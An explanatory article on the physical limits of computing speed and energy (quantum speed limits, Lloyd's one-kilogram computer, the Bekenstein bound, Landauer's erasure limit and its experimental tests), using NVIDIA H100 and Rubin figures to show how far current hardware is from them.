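# Physical speed limits of computation and communication, and how far current hardware is from them

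## Operations, delay and energy: what the limits constrain

Physical limits constrain how fast a machine can process or send information and how little energy it can use to do so. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a physical system can change from one state to another, thermodynamics sets a minimum amount of heat for erasing information (the Landauer limit), relativity rules out signals faster than light, and information theory sets the maximum rate at which a noisy link can carry messages reliably. Current hardware is much closer to some of these limits than to others. Light in an optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, whereas a processor's logic circuits give off several orders of magnitude more heat than thermodynamics requires.

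Each of these distances is a ratio between two numbers, and the ratio means something only if both numbers count the same thing.

### Bits, gates and floating-point operations

A bit has two possible values, 0 and 1. A processor represents it as a high or low voltage on a wire. A logic gate is a small circuit that takes one or more bits and produces another bit by a fixed rule. An AND gate, for example, produces a 1 only if both inputs are 1. Gates consist of transistors, which are switches that a voltage opens and closes. In CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), the technology of nearly all current processors, transistors work in pairs. One connects the gate's output to the power supply and the other connects it to ground, so a simple two-input gate takes four to six transistors. Changing a bit means charging or discharging a wire, and the energy of that charge ends up as heat.

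A clock, which is a voltage that rises and falls at a steady rate, keeps the gates in step. Within one clock cycle, the bits pass through a chain of gates, settle, and enter storage for the next cycle. The H100, a data-centre chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2022, has 80 billion transistors. It runs at about 1.83 gigahertz, or 1.83 billion cycles per second, so each cycle lasts about 0.55 nanoseconds.

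An "operation" can mean a single gate acting on its inputs or a complete arithmetic calculation, which uses hundreds of gates or more. For AI hardware, the usual unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is an addition or multiplication of two numbers in a format similar to scientific notation, with a sign, significant digits and an exponent. Numerical precision is the number of bits each number occupies. Sixteen bits (FP16) can distinguish 65,536 values, eight bits (FP8) 256 and four bits (FP4) 16.

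Low-precision multiplication takes less circuitry because the work of multiplying grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. An FP16 number has 11 significant bits, so the schoolbook method needs 11 × 11 = 121 one-bit products. A common FP8 format has 4 significant bits and needs 16 products, while FP4 has 2 and needs 4. A designer can therefore fit many more FP4 multipliers than FP16 multipliers into the same area. NVFP4, NVIDIA's four-bit format, recovers some of the lost accuracy by attaching a shared scale factor to every group of 16 numbers (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*). Because an FP4 operation involves less work than an FP16 operation, a rate in FLOP per second means little without a stated precision.

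### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time a task takes from start to finish. Throughput is the number of tasks a system completes per second. A processor that classifies photographs one at a time, taking 10 milliseconds for each, classifies 100 per second. Eight such processors working in parallel classify 800 per second, but each photograph still takes 10 milliseconds.

To shorten the wait, engineers have to divide the work on one photograph among the processors, which works only where the parts do not depend on each other's results. Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967, quantifies this limit. If a tenth of a task has to run in sequence, no number of processors can make the whole task more than ten times faster.

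The same distinction applies inside a single chip. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 989 trillion FP16 FLOP per second, or about 540,000 FLOP per clock cycle, with many thousands of multipliers working at once. This averages to about one femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond) per FLOP, but each multiplication takes at least one full cycle, about half a million times longer. A limit on how fast a bit can change should therefore be compared with the delay of a gate or the length of a cycle, not with this average.

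Operators of language models trade total throughput against speed for each user every day. These models produce text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and a server that handles many users together uses its hardware more efficiently but serves each user more slowly. For a rack of NVIDIA's Rubin chips running the model DeepSeek R1, Ibarra and colleagues report 96,446 tokens per second per megawatt when every user receives 300 tokens per second, and 70,703 when every user receives 350. Raising each user's speed by a sixth therefore cuts throughput per megawatt by more than a quarter. The cloud company CoreWeave took the measurements on a pre-production rack, and Ibarra and colleagues did not verify them, so the exact numbers may change.

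### How power ties speed to energy

A watt is one joule per second. It follows that

operations per second = watts ÷ joules per operation.

The H100 is rated at 700 watts, so the equation gives 700 ÷ (989 × 10^12), or about 0.7 picojoules (0.7 × 10^-12 joules) per FP16 FLOP. This figure averages the energy used by everything on the module, including memory, wiring and leakage, over its arithmetic operations. It is also nominal, because NVIDIA defines thermal design power, the usual power rating, as a level for planning cooling and infrastructure, not as a prediction of what a workload will draw.

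The equation turns a limit on energy into a limit on speed. If cooling or the electricity supply fixes the available power, the only way to double the rate of operations is to halve the energy each one uses. Adding chips does not help, because they share the same power. Designs now often start from that power limit. At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, NVIDIA gave the headline performance of its new GPU for a 100-megawatt site, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip with very many parallel arithmetic units, originally used to draw images, that now does most of the computing for AI.

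### The H100 and Rubin as yardsticks

The H100 is a convenient first yardstick because it is well documented and still widely used. The second is Rubin, NVIDIA's newest data-centre GPU in production as of late 2026. It has two large dies in one package and 336 billion transistors, according to NVIDIA. The table gives NVIDIA's current official figures per GPU, with rates in quadrillions (10^15) of FLOP per second.

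| Rubin GPU | Official figure |
|---|---|
| FP16, dense | 4 |
| FP8, dense | 17.5 |
| FP4, dense | 35 |
| FP4, sparse | 50 |
| Memory | 288 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 19.2 terabytes per second |

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes (groups of eight bits) that the processor can read from or write to its memory per second.

Chip makers often advertise a chip's "sparse" rate, which is higher than its "dense" rate. In the usual scheme, two of every four neighbouring values are set to zero, the hardware skips the multiplications by zero, and the maker counts them as performed. This doubles the quoted rate for the H100, but Rubin's sparse FP4 rate is only 1.43 times its dense rate, so halving an advertised sparse rate does not always give the dense rate.

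Users may not get the sparse rate in practice. On earlier chips the scheme applied to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), so users had to prune and retrain the model, and Ibarra and colleagues judge that nobody used it. Rubin applies the pattern to intermediate results while the model runs, which requires no retraining. In July 2026 Ibarra and colleagues objected that NVIDIA had published no data on the loss of accuracy. ServeTheHome reports that NVIDIA has since shown benchmark results in which sparse arithmetic stays close to dense in accuracy, but these are NVIDIA's own tests. Dense figures remain the safer basis for comparing hardware with physical limits, because they count only work that the chip does.

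Headline numbers depend heavily on which operations are counted and at what precision. Rubin's 50 quadrillion operations per second is about 50 times the H100's 989 trillion. Counting sparse operations accounts for a factor of about 1.4, and moving from 16 bits to 4 accounts for 8.75. The remaining factor of 4 is the gain at equal precision, on a package with 4.2 times as many transistors.

The power of a single Rubin GPU is harder to establish because NVIDIA's official ratings cover whole systems. NVIDIA rates a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs at a maximum thermal design power of 227 kilowatts, or 3.15 kilowatts per GPU, including a share of the rack's 36 central processors and networking. The eight-GPU server in NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8* uses about 24 kilowatts, or 3 kilowatts per GPU, again including the other components. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward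 hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives an unofficial figure of 2.3 kilowatts for the GPU alone, up from an earlier 1.8. The H100's 700-watt rating covers only the GPU module, so comparing it with 3.15 kilowatts would exaggerate the growth in power.

NVIDIA's figures for a whole site need a similar adjustment. The company fits 40,000 Rubin GPUs into a 100-megawatt site and gives their combined speed as 1.4 × 10^21 dense FP4 FLOP per second, which is 40,000 times the peak rate of one GPU. But at 227 kilowatts per rack, those GPUs would need about 126 megawatts, excluding cooling. The site stays within 100 megawatts because its software caps the power of individual GPUs and shifts unused allocation between racks, on the assumption that not all of them need maximum power at once. Dividing 100 megawatts by the advertised rate therefore underestimates the energy per operation.

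### Limits of physics, of a technology and of engineering

Some limits, including the speed of light, the Landauer limit and the quantum limit on how fast a state can change, hold for any machine, whatever its material. No design can break them, but a design can sometimes avoid the situations where they apply. For example, the Landauer limit applies to erasing bits, so a computer that erased nothing would not be subject to it.

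Other limits apply only to one technology. In his 2014 Nature review, *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*, Markov puts the lowest supply voltage at which transistors can operate at about 200 millivolts, a fifth of what was then normal. He also notes that the insulating layer in a transistor had shrunk to a thickness of several atoms, so it could not get much thinner. Both are serious obstacles for CMOS, as was the heat that stopped clock rates from rising in the 2000s, but they follow from representing bits by electric charge. A machine could instead use electron spin, the polarization of light or currents in a superconductor, and would face other limits.

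A third group of limits depends on cost and the state of engineering, and can change within months. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026), NVIDIA raised its target for Rubin's memory bandwidth from 13 terabytes per second in early 2025 to 22 in January 2026, then lowered the published figure to 19.2 in September 2026 without explanation. Manufacturing yield, memory prices and cooling capacity are limits of the same sort, and they are often the ones that matter to a company that has to ship a product.

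Engineering limits are easily mistaken for physical ones. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and diffraction prevents a lens from focusing light to an arbitrarily small spot. For the lasers they used, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, the smallest feature should be about 69 nanometres. Markov recounts that manufacturers nevertheless used these lasers for chip generations from 45 down to 14 nanometres, partly by distorting the stencil in advance so that the blurred image came out right. Diffraction still limited the size of the spot, but the spot size did not determine how small a transistor could be.

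Markov uses a finer classification, crossing five levels from earlier work (fundamental physics, materials, devices, circuits, and systems with their software) with five subjects (engineering, design and validation, energy and time, space and time, and information and complexity). He then asks whether each limit is tight, meaning that it obstructs long-term progress. Many fundamental limits are not tight. According to two calculations from physical constants, Moore's law, the periodic doubling of transistor density, could continue for another 150 or 600 years, while the industry's roadmap at the time projected 10 to 20.

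Markov does consider one limit reasonably tight, a bound on the speed of parallel computing that Fisher published in 1988. Suppose a task that needs T steps on one processor is spread over an unlimited number of processors on a flat surface. Because signals travel at a finite speed, only processors within a distance proportional to t can influence the answer in t steps. There are about t² of these, and each performs at most t steps, so together they do at most about t³ steps of work. The time t can therefore be no shorter than roughly the cube root of T, or the fourth root if the processors fill a volume. Ignoring constant factors, a task of a trillion steps would still take at least 10,000 steps on a surface and 1,000 in a volume. The bound applies only to latency, so every added processor can still raise throughput if there are enough separate tasks.

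## The quantum limit on how fast a state can change

Fisher's bound applies to the number of steps in a parallel computation, but not to how long each step lasts. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum for that duration. The less energy a physical system has, the longer it needs to reach a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from its starting state.

A logic step needs a change of this kind because another part of the machine has to read the result. When a NOT gate turns a 0 into a 1, the next gate must respond differently than it would to a 0. If the voltages for 0 and 1 were so close that the next gate sometimes responded to one as if it were the other, the step would fail.

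Quantum mechanics represents a state as a vector of length one. The overlap of two states ranges from 0, when their vectors are at right angles (orthogonal), to 1, when the states are the same. A single measurement can distinguish two states with certainty only if their overlap is 0. A bit therefore cannot flip faster than a system's overlap with its starting state can fall to 0.

### Two bounds from energy

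A system with one exactly defined energy never changes in any observable way. Change requires a superposition, a state that combines several energies. Each component has a phase, which turns like the hand of a clock at a rate proportional to the component's energy. The state changes as these hands drift apart, and they drift faster if the energies differ more. In 1945 Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm expressed this as a lower bound on the time t to reach an orthogonal state:

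t ≥ πħ/2ΔE.

Here ΔE is the standard deviation of the energy, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds.

A system's energy can have a large standard deviation even when its average is low. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having 10,000 units of energy and otherwise has none. Its average energy is one unit, but its standard deviation is about 100. Making the high energy rarer and proportionally higher would raise the standard deviation further without changing the average, so the Mandelstam-Tamm bound alone would allow arbitrarily fast changes at a fixed average energy.

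Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), ruled this out with a second bound:

t ≥ πħ/2E,

where E is the average energy above the ground state, the lowest-energy state the system can have. Since ħ is Planck's constant h divided by 2π, the right-hand side also equals h/4E.

The proof is short. Let p_n be the probability that the system has energy E_n, with the ground state at zero. After a time t, the overlap with the starting state is the size of the complex number

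S = Σ p_n e^(−iE_n t/ħ).

For the states to be orthogonal, the real and imaginary parts of S must both be zero. The real part is the average of cos(E_n t/ħ). For any x of zero or more, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Substituting E_n t/ħ for x and averaging over the energies gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π) Im S.

When S is zero, this reduces to 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, which rearranges to the bound t ≥ πħ/2E. The inequality for the cosine fails for some negative x, so the proof has to measure energy upwards from the ground state.

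A system with equal chances of having energy 0 and energy 2E reaches both bounds exactly. Its average energy and standard deviation are both E. After a time h/4E, the phase of the 2E component has made half a turn, which reverses the component's sign and makes the state orthogonal to the original. After another h/4E, the system returns to its original state.

A computer, however, must pass through a long series of different states. Margolus and Levitin show that the maximum rate for a long series is 2E/h, half the maximum rate for flipping between two states. One extra joule can add at most about 3 × 10^33 distinct states per second. According to *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025), no system can reach the bound if all of its possible states have some probability, as they do in any object above absolute zero.

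### A test with trapped atoms

In *Observing crossover between quantum speed limits*, Ness, Lam and colleagues (2021) tested both bounds on caesium atoms. Laser light held each atom in a small energy valley. A pulse as short as 45 nanoseconds then put the atom into a superposition of two internal states. For one of them, the bottom of the valley lay up to about 217 nanometres to the side, so this part of the atom began to slide towards it. The other part stayed in place as a record of the starting state.

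After a chosen delay, a second pulse made the two parts interfere. The strength of the interference gave the overlap between the moving state and the original. The phase of the interference gave the average energy, and how quickly the overlap first fell gave the standard deviation of the energy.

Ness and colleagues repeated this for 34 combinations of starting state and displacement, and all the data stayed within the region that the two bounds allow. In most cases only the Mandelstam-Tamm bound mattered. In a few cases with small displacements, the standard deviation of the energy exceeded its average, and the Margolus-Levitin bound became stricter at later times. *Quantum highway* (2024) describes the same crossover in experiments with qubits (quantum systems with two basic states, which can store a bit) and a three-level system.

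Both bounds follow from the basic equations of quantum mechanics, so few physicists would have expected a violation. Ness and colleagues' more informative finding was that atoms occupying many energy levels deviated only slightly from the Mandelstam-Tamm bound, even though no system with more than two levels can follow it exactly.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) applied the Margolus-Levitin bound to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, assuming that all of its mass could serve as energy for logic. By E = mc², a kilogram is equivalent to 9.0 × 10^16 joules, and dividing by πħ/2 gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, where an operation is one flip of a bit to an orthogonal state. The rate would be half that if the whole machine had to keep moving to new states.

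Dividing a fixed amount of energy among parallel gates does not raise the total number of operations per second. In Lloyd's analysis, each of N gates gets 1/N of the energy and runs at 1/N of the speed, so a designer can choose between a few fast gates and many slow ones without changing the total.

Hans Bremermann proposed a lower figure in 1962. He combined E = mc² with the uncertainty principle to get a maximum rate of E/h, which is c²/h or 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram. The Margolus-Levitin bound is four times as high, at 4E/h. Lloyd notes that critics faulted Bremermann for misreading the uncertainty relation between energy and time. His number is nevertheless correct if mc² is the highest energy the system can have. The average energy E over a long series of states is then mc²/2, so the maximum rate of 2E/h equals mc²/h.

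A factor of four hardly matters for some uses. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's rate and testing one encryption key per operation, would try every 256-bit key in about two minutes. Trying every 512-bit key would take it about 10^72 years.

Memory is also limited, because a system that can be in W different states can store only log₂ W bits. To estimate W, Lloyd treated the litre as a box of radiation with the energy of one kilogram of matter. The radiation would have a temperature of about 590 million kelvin and could store 2.1 × 10^31 bits.

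The Bekenstein bound is a more general limit. It states that a region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light. For a kilogram within a radius of five centimetres, this is about 10^42 bits, far more than the radiation can store. Black holes reach the bound. If the kilogram collapsed into one, its radius would be 1.5 × 10^-27 metres and its capacity only 3.8 × 10^16 bits, because the bound shrinks with the radius.

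Communication inside the machine is slow by comparison. Light needs about a third of a nanosecond to cross the machine's ten centimetres, and in that time each of the 2.1 × 10^31 bits could flip about 10 billion times. Most of the computer would therefore have to work without waiting for results from the far side, so only a highly parallel task could use its full speed.

Lloyd did not propose the machine as a design. Even if it made only one error in 10 billion operations, removing those errors would require it to radiate about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun. He gave a lower estimate of 10^40 operations per second for a kilogram of ordinary matter. This assumes that each of its roughly 10^25 atomic nuclei stores one bit and that the electromagnetic forces between particles perform the logic, at about 10^15 operations per bit per second.

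### The bound for a real switch

Almost all of the energy in a real computer is in the mass of its atoms and is not used for logic. A fairer test counts only the energy used for switching. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) give a figure of about 10^-16 joules per operation for a transistor of the 5-nanometre generation. They describe this as energy lost to heat, but in CMOS that loss is close to the energy stored on the wire, so it can be used as an estimate of E.

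Under the Margolus-Levitin bound, a system with 10^-16 joules of energy needs at least 1.7 × 10^-18 seconds to change state. A gate that switches in one picosecond (10^-12 seconds) takes about 600,000 times that minimum, and the H100's 0.55-nanosecond clock cycle is about 300 million times as long.

The main reason for the gap is that a transistor represents a bit with many particles. Reilly and Lloyd write that each gate moves millions of electrons. The capacitance they quote, 0.1 femtofarads, would hold only about 600 electrons at one volt, but even 600 is far more than a bit requires. A system with 10^-16 joules of energy can pass through up to 300,000 orthogonal states in a picosecond. Nearly all of these would differ only in details of the electrons' motion that do not affect the next gate.

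The bound is also less informative when the states are far apart. *Demonstration of quantum brachistochrones between distant states of an atom* (2020) describes an experiment that moved atoms between widely separated states as fast as it could while preserving the superposition. Ness and colleagues point out that the Mandelstam-Tamm bound gives far too short a time in such driven systems. A transistor likewise has to move charge from one place to another.

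According to Lloyd, quantum logic gates built from single atoms or nuclear spins already run at the limit, if E counts only the energy of the interaction that flips the qubit. These gates can still be slow, because that energy can be very small.

The bound would leave some room for faster switching even if switches used far less energy. At room temperature, the Landauer limit on the heat from erasing a bit is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, or about 1/35,000 of today's switching energy. A switch that used only this much energy could still change state in about 0.06 picoseconds. However, the speed bound depends on the energy a system has while it changes, which a machine might recover afterwards, while the Landauer limit applies to energy given off as heat.

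### Whether energy limits computing speed in general

Lloyd's calculation assumes that every operation takes the computer to an orthogonal state. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) constructed a theoretical quantum computer for which this is false. It consists of data qubits and a clock register, which records how many gates have acted. Each time the clock advances one step, the next gate acts on the data.

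Jordan starts the clock in a superposition spread over about G steps, where G is the number of gates in the program. In an ordinary computer, such a clock would be at one definite step. Jordan adds idle steps before the program so that no gate has acted at the start, and after it so that the computation has probably finished when someone reads the result. In one worked example, the probability that it has finished is at least 88%.

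The superposition travels along the clock like a broad wave. Advancing it by one step hardly changes the state, because its old and new positions overlap almost completely. The machine passes through only about three orthogonal states during a run, however long the program is. Running all G gates takes about as long as the minimum time for a single bit flip at the same energy. The timing of each gate is very uncertain, but the gates still act in the right order because their timings are correlated.

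Jordan does not conclude that computers could be infinitely fast. If the forces between the qubits have a fixed strength, his basic machine slows down as the program gets longer, though its energy falls even faster. To raise the speed without limit while keeping the energy constant, he would have to make the forces stronger. It is still unknown whether capping their strength would be enough to restore a speed limit, or whether such a low-energy machine could withstand noise.

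Distance also limits speed, because two qubits cannot interact sooner than a signal can travel between them. If they are 0.3 nanometres apart, about the spacing of atoms in a solid, light needs 10^-18 seconds. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) reports Jordan's point that a realistic bound needs assumptions about information density and signal speed as well as energy.

Sinitsyn (2017), in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, reached a similar conclusion with one qubit. The task is to count the 1s in a long string of 0s and 1s, divide the count by 2n, and then output either 0 or n, choosing one that is not the remainder. A conventional computer has to flip at least one stored bit for every 1 it reads, so processing each 1 takes at least πħ/2ΔE.

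Sinitsyn's qubit rotates by 1/n of a half-turn for each 1 in the string, which takes 1/n of the time of a full flip at the same energy. Most of the intermediate states are not orthogonal, so no measurement could reliably tell them apart. But the states for remainders 0 and n are orthogonal, and the final measurement only has to distinguish those two, because either answer is correct for any other remainder. Small errors in the rotation accumulate, so longer strings require more precise control.

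Sinitsyn criticised Jordan's machine as a simulation of a quantum circuit and not a complete algorithm, and doubted that it could correct errors without using more energy. His own example avoids that objection, but it solves a very narrow problem.

Both results are consistent with the Mandelstam-Tamm and Margolus-Levitin bounds, which still limit how soon a system can reach an orthogonal state. The bounds therefore limit the speed of any computer that stores every intermediate result as a readable bit, as all CMOS processors do. Lloyd's figure of 5.4 × 10^50 is a maximum for flips between distinguishable states, but it does not limit the number of gates in every possible quantum computation.

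### Time dilation and exotic memory

Relativity seems to offer another way around a speed limit, by giving the computer more time than its user. A traveller who accelerates away from a computer and meets it again has aged less than the machine. If the computer has run for 20 years and the traveller has aged by one, the computer has had 20 times as long to work as the traveller has waited. General relativity permits spacetimes in which this ratio is infinite, so that a computer could complete an infinitely long calculation in a finite time for the traveller.

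Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that quantum effects prevent this. An accelerating observer perceives empty space as warm, a prediction known as the Unruh effect, and the temperature rises with the acceleration. For a traveller who can survive a temperature T, the gain α over a travel time τ obeys

ln α ≤ πk_B Tτ/ħ,

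where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and τ is the time that passes for the traveller. The gain can grow exponentially but cannot become infinite in a finite time.

The bound is extremely weak in practice, because propulsion would limit any real traveller long before the Unruh effect did. At 300 kelvin the bound allows the gain to multiply by 2.7 every 8 femtoseconds, but reaching that rate would take an acceleration of about 7 × 10^22 metres per second squared. Borsten and Kim's formula gives a factor of about 17 for ten years at the acceleration of Earth's gravity.

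Borsten and Kim find similar obstacles in other spacetimes. In a universe that closes on itself, a traveller could circle round to the computer without accelerating, but would meet increasingly intense vacuum energy, known as the Casimir effect. In anti-de Sitter space, a curved spacetime that theorists often study, the computer could have infinite time, but its environment would be warm, so it would almost certainly meet a particle energetic enough to destroy it eventually.

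Borsten and Kim's argument is less secure for rotating black holes. According to general relativity alone, an observer who falls into one could see the entire future of a computer outside. They find that a single fall can exceed their bound by any amount. They recover the bound only as a long-run average, by arguing that the observer burns up at the inner horizon and cannot do it again. This relies on an unproven principle of quantum gravity.

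The Bekenstein bound is the corresponding limit on memory. Borsten and Kim argue, again on the basis of conjectures about quantum gravity, that a designer could not exceed it by storing information in a huge number of particle types, or in fields that can take many different values in empty space. Their analysis also assumes that the observer has a physical body. They leave aside the case of a mind that consisted only of information, which could travel as a light signal, for which no time passes.

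## The minimum heat of erasing a bit

In 1961, IBM physicist Rolf Landauer proposed the limit now named after him. It applies to erasing a bit, which means resetting it to a fixed value, such as 0, using the same procedure whether the bit held 0 or 1. A machine that first read the bit and then used a different procedure for each value would have a record of the old value, so the information would still exist.

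### Deriving the limit

The simplest memory is a box that holds a single gas particle, with a removable partition in the middle. The bit is 0 if the particle is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. The walls are at temperature T, and the particle constantly exchanges energy with them.

To reset the bit to 0, an operator removes the partition, slowly pushes a piston in from the right until it reaches the middle, then replaces the partition and withdraws the piston. The particle is now on the left, wherever it began. In the ideal case only the piston's inward stroke takes work. A single particle in a volume v exerts an average pressure of k_B T/v, so halving the volume from V to V/2 takes

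W = ∫ (k_B T/v) dv = k_B T ln 2.

The particle's average energy depends only on the temperature, which has not changed, so all of this work leaves the box as heat.

A cleverer mechanism could not do better, because the second law of thermodynamics leads to the same number. The entropy of a system with N equally likely states is k_B ln N. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has two states before erasure and one afterwards, so its entropy falls by k_B ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. They gain Q/T when they absorb heat Q, which gives

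Q ≥ k_B T ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, the minimum heat of erasing a bit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. Physicists often use k_B T as the unit, which is about 4.1 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. In that unit, the limit is 0.69 k_B T.

Erasing a bit with the minimum heat moves entropy from the memory to the surroundings without creating any. According to *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024), the heat equals k_B T ln 2 plus T times any entropy created, so friction and erasing too quickly both add to it.

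*Algorithmic Entropy and Landauer’s Principle Link Microscopic System Behaviour* quotes Lloyd's microscopic explanation for the heat of erasure. The laws of motion never take two different states of an isolated system to the same final state. If a memory's two states merge into one, the difference between them must remain elsewhere, usually in the motion of nearby molecules, where nobody can read it.

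### Which gates erase information

A NOT gate erases nothing, because its input can always be worked out from its output. An AND gate erases information, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) lists NAND, OR and XOR as other gates that lose information.

If all four input pairs are equally likely, the inputs of an AND gate carry two bits of information. Its output is 0 three quarters of the time and carries only 0.81 bits. The gate therefore loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 3.4 × 10^-21 joules of heat at room temperature. An XOR gate, which outputs 1 only if its inputs differ, loses exactly one bit.

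A logic gate loses information only when the circuit discards its inputs. If the circuit keeps them, no states merge and Landauer's limit does not apply, which is the basis of reversible computing. A CMOS NOT gate loses no information, but it still gives off heat because of how the circuit handles charge.

### Measuring the heat

Nobody tested Landauer's principle for about 50 years, partly because the heat is so small. In most tests since then, experimenters have tracked the memory's motion and calculated the work from the forces on it, rather than measuring the heat directly. This calculation leaves out the far greater energy used by the lasers, cameras and magnets around the memory.

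The first test, in 2012, used a silica bead two micrometres wide in water. A laser beam jumped back and forth between two points about a micrometre apart, giving the bead two resting places, or wells, with an energy barrier between them. To erase the bit, Bérut's team lowered the barrier from more than 8 k_B T to 2.2 k_B T, moved the cell so that the water dragged the bead towards the chosen well, and raised the barrier again. Bérut and colleagues reported in a fuller 2015 account that the average heat fell as erasure slowed, towards 0.72 k_B T for infinitely slow erasure.

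This agreement depended on some corrections. The bead ended in the correct well at most about 95% of the time, because it could hop back while the barrier was rising, and the minimum heat is lower for incomplete erasure. Bérut and colleagues therefore averaged only the runs that ended correctly. The limit applies only to the average, and some of those runs released less heat than the limit, or even absorbed heat in a few cases, because random kicks from the water pushed the bead the right way.

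Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, achieved complete erasure. A camera located a 200-nanometre particle every 10 milliseconds, and a computer applied a voltage to imitate the force of the desired well. A barrier of 13 k_B T kept the particle from hopping back, and the work approached 0.71 ± 0.03 k_B T for slow erasure. In a control experiment, they lowered and raised the barrier without pushing the particle to one side, so it could still end in either well. The work then approached 0.05 ± 0.03 k_B T. This is strong evidence that the work of erasure comes from merging two states and not from manipulating the barrier.

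Magnets provided a test closer to practical memory. In *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014), Hong, Lambson and colleagues used nickel-iron magnets less than 100 nanometres across, each magnetised in one of two directions. They applied one magnetic field to remove the barrier between the two directions and another to set the direction, and calculated the energy lost from how the magnetisation lagged behind the fields. At room temperature they measured 1.45 ± 0.35 k_B T, about twice the limit. A second series of runs gave 1.0 ± 0.22 k_B T. They attribute the excess mainly to magnets misaligned by about one degree.

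*Quantum-enhanced Landauer erasure and storage* (Gaudenzi, Burzurí and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that stored bits at 1 kelvin in single magnetic molecules, each containing eight iron ions. Erasing a bit took (1.18 ± 0.33) × 10^-23 joules, compared with a limit of 0.96 × 10^-23. A sideways magnetic field let the molecules' spins tunnel through the energy barrier between their two states, which shortened their response time from 71 seconds to an estimated 196 nanoseconds, so the same bit could be stored stably and reset quickly.

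The most precise of these tests used a cantilever, a tiny flexible beam that vibrates about 1,090 times a second. A nearby electrode creates the two wells. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (Barros, Whitelam and colleagues, 2026) reports that slow erasures of this memory match the limit to within 1%. These erasures typically last about a fifth of a second, compared with tens of seconds for the bead in water.

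*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment in which erasing a bit, stored as the position of a bead in two unequal wells, took less energy than the usual limit of k_B T ln 2. If the destination well is wider, a bead that moves there gains entropy because it has more room. This gain offsets part of the entropy lost by merging the two states, so the second law still holds.

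### The dispute over the principle

Jun and colleagues write that the theory has persuaded most physicists but that some authors remain sceptical. A prominent critic is the philosopher of science John Norton. Part of his objection concerns Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that would violate the second law by sorting fast molecules from slow ones, creating a temperature difference without doing work. Charles Bennett, also of IBM, argued that the demon must eventually erase its records of what it observes, and that the heat of erasure cancels its gain. Norton and John Earman replied that this is circular, since the usual derivation of Landauer's principle assumes the second law.

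Norton also disputes the derivation itself. A memory that holds a 0 has its particle confined to the left side. In his view, the memory does not gain thermodynamic entropy just because nobody knows which value it holds, so the usual proofs are wrong to treat it like a box in which the particle can move freely between both sides.

Bennett accepted that Landauer's principle is in a sense a consequence of the second law, but found it useful because it identifies the step at which a computer has to release heat. James Ladyman and colleagues offered a proof that avoids the disputed step by considering a device that must work whichever value the bit holds. Norton answered that the operations their proof allows could be combined to erase data without creating entropy, and that the proof leaves out the random thermal motion that would disrupt any machine on a molecular scale.

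The experiments confirm the predicted work on the memory, but they do not fully settle this argument because they leave out the energy needed to drive the process, which is the subject of Norton's last objection. His objection gives little hope of computing with less energy, because overcoming thermal motion would add to the energy an erasure needs.

### The cost of reliability

Thermal motion can also flip a bit accidentally. On each attempt, the probability of crossing a barrier of height E is roughly exp(−E/k_B T). The bead experiment fits this rule well. Raising the barrier from 2.2 to 8 k_B T should make the bead stay in its well about 330 times as long, and Bérut and colleagues report times of about 10 and 3,000 seconds, a ratio of about 300.

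For an error probability of 10^-20, the barrier must be k_B T ln(10^20), or about 46 k_B T. This is 66 times the Landauer limit, or 1.9 × 10^-19 joules at room temperature. The H100's 80 billion transistors go through 1.83 billion cycles per second, so even with a 10^-20 chance of a thermal error per transistor per cycle, the chip would make one or two errors every second. Reducing this to one a year would take a barrier of about 64 k_B T, since each tenfold reduction in errors adds only 2.3 k_B T to the barrier.

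A machine that raises and lowers a barrier slowly can recover nearly all the energy it put in, so it can lose far less energy than the barrier's height. Jun and colleagues' control experiment raised and lowered a barrier of 13 k_B T with almost no energy loss. The review *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* cites a logically reversible operation that lost only 0.01 k_B T on a bit with an energy of 30 k_B T. The factor of 66 applies only to circuits that throw away a bit's energy whenever the bit changes. Ordinary CMOS does this, and its switching energy is also far above 46 k_B T.

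### The cost of speed

Erasure reaches the Landauer limit only if it is infinitely slow. Faster erasure produces extra heat through friction. Moving a particle a distance d in a time τ requires a speed of d/τ, and in a liquid the drag force is proportional to speed. The energy lost is force times distance, so it is proportional to d²/τ, and halving the time doubles the extra heat.

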